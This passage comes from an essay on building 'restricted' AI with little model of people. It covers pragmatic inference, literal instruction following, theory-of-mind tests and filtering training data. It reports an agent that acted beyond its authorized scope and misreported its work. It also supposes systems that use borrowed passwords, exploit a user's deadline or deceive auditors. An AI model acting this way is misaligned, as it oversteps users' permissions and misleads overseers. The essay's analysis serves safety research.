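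A word's cost matters because a listener learns from its absence only if the speaker could easily have used it. If "circle" has a cost of about 0.69 on the model's scale, a speaker who means the blue circle is as likely to say "blue" as "circle", and the probabilities for "blue" return to 50/50.

The rationality parameter, α, sets how much the listener infers from the speaker's choice of words. With equal priors and no costs, the probability that "blue" means the blue square is (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α), which is 60% when α is 1 and about 94% when α is 5. More generally, *Colors in Context* (2017) describes how, when speakers choose the best expression more reliably, a listener should treat any other choice as a stronger sign that they meant something else.

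This can make a pragmatic listener worse than a literal one. Suppose a user doesn't know the word "circle" and says "blue" equally often for the blue circle and the blue square. Each object should then get a probability of 50%, but a pragmatic listener with α set to 5 assigns a 94% probability to the square.

### Thin and rich models of the speaker

For three shapes and four words, designers can write all of this down by hand. They could make every object equally likely, assume that no word takes effort to say, and set α to 1. I call this a thin speaker model. It is a human model because it predicts what people will say, but it would be useless for manipulating anybody.

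Open requests require much more human knowledge. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) gives the example of a listener who hears "red object" and concludes that the speaker doesn't mean the red dress, because "red dress" would have been more specific. This works only if the listener expects people to know the word "dress" and to find it as natural as "object". Nobody can list such expectations by hand for a whole language. The paper uses a language model, which researchers can estimate from data, as the cost of an utterance, so the cost is a statistical record of how people talk.

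The prior must also cover more possibilities. A shape game has three possible referents, but "make the bracket easy to remove" could have many purposes, such as weekly cleaning, an annual inspection or a plan to sell the pump. Their probabilities depend on how workshops run and what annoys the people who work in them.

A designer who restricts the domain can keep the speaker model simple by listing the possible purposes. For the bracket, the list might contain only "weekly removal" and "yearly removal", equally likely at first. If the designer estimates that 80% of engineers who remove a bracket weekly mention wing bolts, and only 20% of those who remove it yearly do, then a request that mentions wing bolts makes weekly removal 80% likely. The speaker model here is just two estimates, but someone has to know engineers well enough to make them, and the system will misjudge anyone whose purpose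 isn't listed.

### Experiments with instructions

Following instructions is very different from choosing between shapes, because it usually requires several actions in order. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), an early step toward this, Fried and colleagues added pragmatic inference to systems that gave and followed instructions for sequences of actions that depend on each other. The systems performed better with it than without it, in most cases substantially.

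Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, went further by combining what a person says with what the person does. Their system, CLIPS, helps someone in a grid of rooms reach one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block many routes, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The assistant doesn't know which gem the person wants, so it has to work out how to help from the person's movements and an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?"

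CLIPS works roughly like this:

1. It starts by treating all the gems as equally likely goals.
2. For each gem, a planning program works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together at low cost. The program allows for people who don't plan perfectly.
3. CLIPS picks out the important actions in each plan, such as handing over a key, and forms possible commands from them. A large language model estimates how likely a person would be to express each command in the words that the assistant received.
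4. CLIPS raises the probability of a gem if both the person's movements and the person's words fit the plan for reaching it.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems that are still possible.

CLIPS doesn't use its own past actions as evidence about the person's goal. If it did, it might infer after standing still that the person wants a gem they can reach without help.

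Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with several alternatives on 30 of these problems. Two were literal assistants that worked out which command the words expressed but ignored the person's goal and movements. If several keys or doors fitted the command, the "naive" assistant chose one at random and the "efficient" assistant chose the one that took the least effort. Two other alternatives were versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the movements. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge 15 problems each.

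In the table, precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that the method chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
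| CLIPS, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

One problem shows why the literal assistants did badly. The person asks for a single red key, but reaching the red gem takes two. CLIPS picks up both keys, while the literal assistants pick up only the one requested.

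CLIPS also did well on the 25 problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in VirtualHome, a household simulator. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out to bring three of each. Across the problems, the literal assistant found 70% of the right help and CLIPS found all of it, although 13% of the help it chose was wrong. Plans with the literal assistant were 48% longer.

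These results probably overstate how much pragmatic inference helps in everyday use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to test it, so the instructions were unusually ambiguous. A simulated person carried out the rest of each task by following a joint plan, which is what CLIPS assumes people do, but real users change their minds and make bad plans. The GPT-4V result is also weak evidence about current systems. It came from an old model that was given one still image and no worked examples, and its 0.29 is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems.

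The comparison is still useful for restricted AI because all the methods used a large language model to interpret the words, so they all benefited from training on human text. The literal assistants lacked the assumption that the speaker wants one of four gems and plans fairly sensibly to get it. The words-only version of CLIPS had this assumption and reached a recall of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for the efficient literal assistant. Most of the improvement therefore came from a simple model of the speaker that fits in a few lines of code, at least in this small world.

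CLIPS is not a restricted AI, though, because it depends on a language model to recognise all the ways of asking for a key. A designer could replace that model with a fixed list of phrasings, but the system could then no longer handle free-form requests. The list of goals is also hard to extend, because CLIPS checks every possible goal and command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many.

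The method itself may also pose a safety concern. A program that infers goals from behaviour could infer an overseer's goals as easily as those of somebody looking for a gem, if it had enough information about overseers. The speaker model in CLIPS is simple because its designers gave it a small world, so a restricted AI that learned about the wider world might soon develop a more detailed one.

### Commercial models that take instructions more literally

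Developers of commercial language models also have to decide how much a model should infer. In 2025, several made their models more literal. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the company trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred intent more liberally. The guide warns developers that they may have to rewrite old prompts, but adds that the model is easier to steer and that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

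A literal model may leave out steps it isn't told to take. In the same guide, OpenAI recommends reminding GPT-4.1 of three things a human programmer would probably take for granted: to keep going until it has solved the problem, to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan. These reminders raised the model's score on an internal test of software repair by close to 20%.

In 2025, Anthropic similarly advised customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" that they might need to ask Claude 4 models to do so, because it had trained these models to follow instructions more precisely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, Huryn (2026) quoted Anthropic's migration guide as warning that the model "will not silently generalize" from its instructions, and reported that it was better than its predecessor at structured work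 but worse at following vague prompts.

Models haven't all changed in the same direction. OpenAI recommended describing the desired outcome to its later model GPT-5.5, which was better at turning a clear goal into concrete steps.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5, uses "can you suggest some changes" as an example of an ambiguous request. Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even though the user may have wanted it to make them. Anthropic offers developers two opposite instructions for when the user's intent is unclear. One is to infer the most useful action and carry it out. The other is to give information and recommendations, and to edit files only on an explicit request.

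Even the cautious reading of "can you suggest some changes" isn't strictly literal. Taken literally, the question is whether the model is able to suggest changes, and the answer is "yes". A model that responds with suggestions has already inferred that the question is a request.

This limits what designers of restricted AI can conclude from these models. Claude and GPT-4.1 learned from huge amounts of human text, and their developers then trained them to act less on their guesses about what users want. A literal model of this kind may still predict that the user would like the changes made. Its literalness is a habit of behaviour, and doesn't show that a system without the underlying knowledge could understand the instructions at all.

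### Agents that do more than they were asked

Other systems go wrong by doing too much. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with less human help, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes problems with "scope authorization" in internal tests. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

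Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness" but didn't quite meet the bar for staying within its scope and authorization, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The two results may be connected, since a model that has learned not to give up early might also have learned not to stop and check, but Jain's remarks don't establish this. Progress on one also needn't always come at the expense of the other. OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope.

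This may not have been a failure of pragmatic inference, because an agent can be right about what the user wants and still lack permission to do it. For example, an assistant might correctly infer that a researcher wants a dataset and then use a colleague's password to download it. A better model of the researcher's wishes might not prevent this unless it included the researcher's views on how to get the data. It is unclear from the public reports whether GPT-6.1 Astra misjudged what users would have allowed or judged it correctly and went ahead anyway.

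Permissions may be easier for a restricted AI to handle than wishes. A designer can give a bracket-design program access to a parts catalogue but not to the ordering system. The program then stays within its scope without needing any information about why people would object to it placing orders.

### Should a restricted AI follow the words?

The best argument for literal execution is that users can predict it. If a command always means the same thing, users can learn what it does, and an inspector who doesn't know who gave the command can still check whether the system obeyed. Mistakes are also easier to trace. When the literal assistant brings one key instead of two, the person can see that the request used the singular "key" and correct it. If a pragmatic system brings the wrong object, the fault may lie in its prior, its costs or its estimate of how carefully the person speaks.

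Users can also adapt. Speakers leave things unsaid partly because they expect the listener to fill them in, and they stop once they know the listener won't. OpenAI's advice to rewrite old prompts for GPT-4.1 relies on this. The designers of a restricted AI could expect the same of trained engineers, though probably not of the general public.

The argument against literal execution is that a request can leave out a requirement whose absence does harm. Practice doesn't help users state requirements they have never thought about. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at searching for solutions. Suppose an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that will hold the pump. A weak program might follow those words by offering a thinner version of an ordinary bracket. A powerful one might follow the same words and find an exotic alloy that saves another 30 grams, costs more than the pump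 and gives off toxic dust when somebody drills it.

Literal execution also requires choices that the words don't settle. If three red keys are within reach, "pick up the red key" doesn't specify which one to pick up, so the literal assistants needed an extra rule. In the gem problems, choosing the easiest key worked no better than choosing at random, and both rules led to plans about 55% longer than those of CLIPS.

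Defenders of literal execution can reply that the system should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose a wrong choice wastes ten minutes and answering a question takes one. After hearing "blue", the literal listener is at 50/50, so guessing would waste five minutes on average and it should ask. The 60/40 listener should also ask, because guessing would waste four minutes on average. The listener that is 94% sure should go ahead, because guessing would waste only about 36 seconds on average.

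A system can therefore ask questions instead of relying on knowledge of the speaker. The literal system asks more questions, but it doesn't need a prior or a rationality parameter, and it won't make mistakes from overconfidence in either. A designer who wants a system with little knowledge of people could reasonably accept the extra questions. CLIPS doesn't ask any, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that later versions should plan ahead for what they could learn about a person's goal, including by asking.

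But a system can only ask about a gap it has noticed, as with the gloves in the earlier bracket example. It can tell that three keys match "the red key", but to notice that someone who asked for one key needs two, it would have to know something about the person's goal. It wouldn't ask about toxic dust either, because "lightest" isn't ambiguous when read literally.

Too many questions also make a system tiresome to use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For longer tasks, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable and reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. The model should stop if it gets stuck, the scope changes significantly or the user has a decision to make, and before any irreversible or destructive action.

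A restricted AI could follow parts of this advice without a model of the speaker. Its designers can list the actions that are hard to undo, such as cutting metal, spending money or deleting a drawing, and require confirmation before each. The system can also state its assumptions about loads and materials. Recognising a significant change of scope is harder. If the lightest bracket would require moving the pump to another wall, the system has to judge whether the engineer would consider that part of the same job.

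## What training on human text brings with it

A restricted AI that accepts free-form requests will probably need a language model, as CLIPS did. Ideally, the model would learn what the words mean without learning much about the people who wrote them, but the way language models learn makes this difficult.

### Why predicting text rewards modelling its authors

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give the model the start of a document, without telling it who wrote the document or why, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the document.

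Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why the model may learn about authors anyway. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions about what to communicate, and these intentions shape their words. An author's beliefs mostly stay the same throughout a document, so evidence of them in the first half helps to predict the second. If a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", facts about root vegetables don't help much with predicting the next word. The model will do better if it can predict what else a person with this odd belief would believe.

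Andreas demonstrated the effect with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists. Each article is a series of statements that its author believes.

Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap. A model that ignores the author can only give a 50% chance that the next statement will come from list A. But if the first five statements all came from list A, the author can't be a B-type, and an author who believes both lists would produce such a run only once in 32 articles. The author is therefore an A-type with probability 1 / (1 + 1/32), or about 97%, and the next statement will come from list A with a probability of about 98.5%. If it does, using this information cuts the model's penalty for being unsure about the list from 1 bit to about 0.02 bits. Because training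 favours whatever reduces the penalty, it favours inferring the author's type.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could then read the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the author's type, and this representation influenced what it wrote.

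Something similar happens with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. According to Andreas, a single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted this with 92% accuracy. Holding the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network still made serious grammatical mistakes, so a model can learn something about people before it masters grammar.

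Another of Andreas's examples uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model had learned something about what different kinds of people would say, as well as some of the facts.

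The experiments found representations of narrow things, such as one reviewer's attitude, and Andreas doesn't claim that the models of 2022 had a general understanding of people. The incentive to model an author depends on how much doing so improves predictions. It should be small for a table of steel densities, which would look much the same whoever compiled it, and large for an argument between colleagues.

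### One sentence teaches several things

To do well at predicting the sentence "Priya put the wrench back before her supervisor noticed it was gone," a model needs grammar and word meanings, including that "her" probably refers to Priya. It needs some knowledge of the world, such as that a wrench can't be in two places at once. It also needs knowledge of minds and social life, including that supervisors can be unaware of things, that they tend to disapprove of missing tools, and that Priya doesn't want hers to find out.

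The designers of a restricted AI want to leave out most knowledge of minds and social life. But the training penalty for each token is a single number, which doesn't show what kind of knowledge would have improved the prediction.

A model might still learn some kinds of knowledge without others. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) note in *On Emergent Social World Models* that a model may learn grammar fairly easily from local patterns of words. Understanding what a speaker means in context seems harder to learn from text alone, because the speaker's thoughts don't appear directly in the words.

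### False-belief tests and the dispute over them

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to people "theory of mind", and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone reads the label without looking inside. A child or a language model passes by predicting that this person expects chocolate. In another kind of story, someone leaves their keys in a bowl and goes out, and then someone else moves the keys to a drawer.

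Kosinski (2024) gave 40 such tasks to 11 language models. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, so the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tests and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. Indirect requests, such as "can you suggest some changes", matter most for instructions.

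Ullman (2023) objected that small changes to the stories could break the result. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such change, making the popcorn bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool them. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often failed to account for the change in belief. It may have learned how such stories usually end without tracking what the person could see.

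According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman's eight scenarios were based on only two of the 40 tasks. Kosinski's published test also has controls in which the person isn't mistaken, for example because the container is open or somebody has told them the truth.

Smaller models often fail these controls. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, ran the test on several openly available models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 87.5% of the mislabelled-container stories right, but only 41% of those where the container was open. Ullman had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable.

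Models also respond too strongly to particular words. Rivière and Jones (2026) found in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even one who knew the truth. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models, suggests a plausible reason. People often write "she thinks the shop is open" when the shop may be closed, so a model could learn to associate "thinks" with mistakes.

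The dispute is partly about whether models really have a theory of mind, which a restricted AI's designers don't need to settle. A model that has only learned how people use "thinks" can still predict something about people, so it has a human model in the sense that matters here. But the fragility of that human model does affect the risk, because a system that can't tell whether somebody has seen into a transparent bag would have trouble keeping track of what an auditor has noticed. Relying on this weakness to last would be unwise, since larger models trained on more text tend to do better on these tests.

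### When these abilities appear in training

After learning to predict text, a commercial model usually learns from examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and learns to produce the kinds of answers people prefer (preference optimisation). Both stages involve a lot of human judgement, so a designer might hope to avoid most of the social knowledge by leaving them out.

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this wouldn't be enough. It tests 22 models at different stages of training on pairs of replies that mean roughly the same thing but have different social effects. In one example, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply admits to having been lazy lately, while the other jokes, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why somebody might choose one reply over the other.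 GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten by comparing them with references that people had checked.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already scored about 6 before any fine-tuning. Scores after preference optimisation were generally 8 or higher. Larger models and models trained on more text did better. Fine-tuning may have raised scores partly by making the models' writing clearer, since the test requires a written explanation. But Yu and colleagues also gave models without fine-tuning an older test of implied meaning, with yes-or-no answers. The OLMo-2 model with 32 billion parameters got 75.5% right, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3 in earlier research.

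Models seem to develop false-belief reasoning later. Rivière and Jones tested saved copies of two families of models from successive points in training. Performance rose above chance relatively late in the prediction stage, and only in models that were large enough and had processed enough text. Fine-tuning helped most when a character in the story had a false belief and the story didn't hint at it with a word like "thinks".

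A designer could therefore try using a small model, or stopping training early, in the hope of getting grammar without much theory of mind. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the untuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was right 82% of the time when the container's label was accurate but only 20.5% when it was misleading. But a small model also has less world knowledge and follows complicated instructions less well. And a model that fails a false-belief test may still know something about people, since even the primitive network trained on Amazon reviews could tell what pleased customers.

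### Trying to find the social part inside a model

Another approach is to train a model on ordinary text and then remove its social knowledge. This would be much easier if the knowledge sat in a distinct part of the network. Tests of behaviour can't show whether it does, so researchers have tried disabling parts of models.

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that most affect theory-of-mind scores by estimating how sensitive a model's performance on false-belief stories was to each one. They selected the parameters with the most effect, then excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary web text, to damage theory of mind without damaging language. They replaced each parameter still selected with an average value.

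Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters substantially reduced its average score in most cases, while random changes did not. The table gives some results before and after the change. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Average score (%) | Mislabelled container (%) | Open container (%) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
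| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66 → 32 | 42 → 50 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96 | 41 → 17 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 55 → 25 | 80 → 52.5 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 58 → 45.5 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 74 → 73 | 50.5 → 41 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Despite the precautions, the damage spread beyond theory of mind. Most of the models did worse on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and became significantly worse at copying text, especially long passages. Wu and colleagues traced this to how most of the models track word order. These models rotate their internal representation of each word by an angle that depends on its position. The changed parameters disturbed this process, which also led the models to attend to the wrong words. Jamba, which doesn't use this method, had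 no drop in its average score.

The experiment therefore doesn't seem to have found a place where social knowledge is stored. To follow a story about moved keys, a model has to keep track of who did what and in what order, so anything that disrupts word order will damage its answers. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, said similarly in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that models use patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words to make social inferences.

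But the experiment doesn't show that language and social knowledge are inseparable either. It used one way of choosing parameters, and another might cause less damage elsewhere. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 amounts of change for each model and reported the most harmful. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the score for mislabelled containers rose, and the average fell mainly because the model became worse at recognising when somebody knew the truth.

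Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the question more directly. They compared 48 models and found that those with better theory of mind also tended to be better at working out implied meanings, with a correlation of 0.68. They then used a method from brain research to look for signs, in 20 of the models, that the two abilities rely on the same parts of a model. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed a story about somebody's beliefs, and compared this with its activity for a similar story that could be understood without considering beliefs. One control story, for instance, is about an outdated bus timetable, which is wrong without anybody being mistaken. They switched off the units whose activity differed most between the stories, up to 1% of the total, and tested the model again.

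Scores fell for theory of mind and implied meaning, but not clearly on two tests of basic language ability. This looks like the result a designer would want, since basic language could survive without social reasoning. But a model that lost theory of mind would also lose some of its ability to interpret indirect requests.

The evidence for either conclusion is weak. As a control, Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the same number of units that had shown little difference between the stories. Theory-of-mind scores fell by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical analysis when they switched off the chosen units, only 0.06 more than in the control. The estimate for basic language was so imprecise that those scores could have fallen by a similar amount. Switching off the chosen units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a story, so the shared machinery may have more to do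 with following a situation than with understanding people.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model in the first place instead of removing it afterwards. The best recent evidence comes from work on dangerous or specialised subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that had as little medical knowledge as possible but still had knowledge of other subjects, including biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

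Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, whereas most earlier work had removed whole documents. They did this because an article about farming may contain one sentence about a disease and still be useful. To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the whole training set with little compute.

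Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the classifier. In the first, the model could still read the medical tokens, but training didn't reward it for predicting them. In the second, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, so the model never received them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford compared them with models trained on unfiltered text.

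The second method worked best, and its effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could have matched the filtered model at predicting medical text with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was only about one 30th. Models with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. They also answered health questions correctly far less often, by a factor that Rathi and Radford give as 10 in one place and 20 in another, and one model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

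The models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other exam subjects, and they showed no major loss on a set of general instructions. This last result is encouraging for restricted AI because it shows that a model can lose most of its knowledge of a large subject and still follow instructions about other things.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had already filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which decided which to keep. They observed no harm to unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training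 on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

### Can developers filter out people as they filter out medicine?

Human psychology is harder to filter out of training text than medicine, because most documents have little to do with medicine, while people appear in nearly all prose. Even an engineering manual explains what the operator will probably forget. A filter for human psychology would have to flag words such as "want", "said", "sorry" and "thinks", and discarding every document with two of them would leave very little. Filtering individual tokens would keep more of the text, but Rathi and Radford found that their models got worse at everything as the filter became more aggressive.

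Medical words are also easier to do without than words about what people want. A system that designs brackets can manage without knowing what a catheter is, but to take instructions it has to understand "need", "prefer" and "avoid". A model learns what these words mean from text about people wanting things, so if a filter removed all such text, the system would lose part of the language people use to give instructions.

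Even deciding what the filter should remove would be hard. Doctors could probably agree on whether "insert the catheter" is medical. It's less clear whether "tighten the bolts before the inspector arrives" contains social knowledge, or how much of the sentence would have to go. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in wrong labels made filtering much less effective. They also note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A model might learn about people in the same way from whatever the filter missed.

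Toxic language may be a better comparison than medicine, because whether a remark is insulting depends on who says it to whom. Developers have often filtered out toxic text, and their models produce less of it. But according to research that Rathi and Radford cite, these models also become worse at recognising toxic text and harder to train to respond to it properly. The medical models didn't have this problem. After training to refuse health questions, models filtered with the placeholder method refused them twice as often as unfiltered models, but refused few other requests. Rathi and Radford think this is because a filtered model can easily tell medical words from words it knows. Insults and remarks about people's feelings consist mostly of familiar words.

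Designers can still get some benefit from filtering out only part of the text about people. Some of the most dangerous social knowledge belongs to fairly limited subjects, such as interrogation, fraud, and how auditors work and what they tend to miss. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, which might make it harder for a model to deceive them. They expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering, but they haven't tested it.

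### Starting with very little text

A developer could also begin with a small collection of text and add only what the system needs. Two projects show that a model can learn a good deal of language this way. In *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write fluent and fairly consistent stories. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child encounters before adulthood. The best entries have done well on tests of grammar.

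But both collections contain a lot of social content. Children's stories are largely about what the characters want, fear and misunderstand, and much of the BabyLM text is conversation. These projects show that a model can learn grammar from much less text than commercial models use, but not that it can learn grammar from text with little social content.

To find out, somebody could build a similar collection from technical material. A large language model could write millions of short instructions about brackets, pumps and pipes, each with a drawing or calculation as the answer. The resulting model might learn "light", "bolt" and "twice as strong" with very little psychology. It would probably struggle with an engineer who wrote "nothing too fiddly, please", unless the collection included such phrases and what people mean by them. The large model would also pass on some of its own assumptions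 about engineers through the examples it chose to write. (Another possibility, which keeps more ordinary language, is to attach a language component trained on general text to an agent that learns everything else in a simulated world.)

None of these methods controls what a model receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological knowledge when somebody supplied it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. A restricted AI may be able to use an engineer's remark about her director in the same way.

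## What the wording of one request reveals about its author

Even if developers could keep every fact about people out of a restricted AI's training data, users would still supply some in their requests. Suppose a user types this invented request, which is 148 characters long:

> Pls design aluminium bracket for sump pump in basement of our school, it must to hold 12 kg with FoS of 2, need drawing before inspection on Friday.

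A reader can learn about the user from what the request asks for, including its topic, purpose and urgency. The wording can also provide clues through its spelling, dialect, formality, technical vocabulary and traces of another language.

| Part of the request | What a reader might infer | Source of the clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "sump pump in basement of our school" | The user works for a school whose basement takes in water | What |
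| "need drawing before inspection on Friday" | The user is short of time, and somebody else will check the work | What |
| "FoS of 2" (factor of safety) | The bracket must survive twice the load; the user has some engineering training | Both |
| "12 kg" | The load; the user works in metric units | Both |
| "aluminium" | The user probably didn't learn American spelling | How |
| "it must to hold", and no "a" or "the" | English probably isn't the user's first language | How |
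| "Pls" | The user is writing informally or in a hurry | How |

The designers of a restricted AI have the most reason to worry about wording that reveals the user's deadline. Somebody who needs a drawing by Friday may not check it carefully, and a system trying to get a flawed design approved could exploit that. The user's first language would be much less useful to such a system.

### Guessing personal attributes

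*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models can infer things that people never meant to disclose. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

Their main test used many messages per person. They collected comments by 520 Reddit users, an average of about 11 each, and hand-labelled attributes such as age, sex, location, occupation and income. Most users' comments totalled less than 4,000 characters, and the longest collections were about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

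The 85.5% figure is closer to how often GPT-4 found something that a careful person had also found than to the share of facts it could work out about any Reddit user. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to give away personal information, and counted only the labels they were quite certain about.

They also ran a test that comes closer to a single request. GPT-4 received one question and one synthetic answer at a time, and correctly inferred 73.7% of the hidden attributes. Accuracy fell from 94.7% for the easiest answers to 64.7% for the hardest. Again, the researchers had discarded answers that didn't contain the intended clue, so an ordinary request would probably reveal less.

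*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used much more text per person. Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves, for example by age or gender, and asked the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The first 5% of a history contained most of the evidence about country and gender, but that could still be dozens of messages.

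Zaman and Garimella found that the model tended to treat technical subjects as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign of a Western country, and fluent English as a sign of an American. It recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A request for a bracket is technical, so it might lead to these mistakes. A system that wrongly assumes its user is a young American man still has a human model, and may act on it.

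Some models will guess who wrote a question even when it contains no evidence about its author. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked for the author's gender, race, social status, education and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always guessed, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. The guesses were mostly male, white, urban, well-off and well educated. Because there were no right answers, the experiment measured only willingness to guess. GPT-5 may have had similar associations without reporting them.

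### First languages and individual authors

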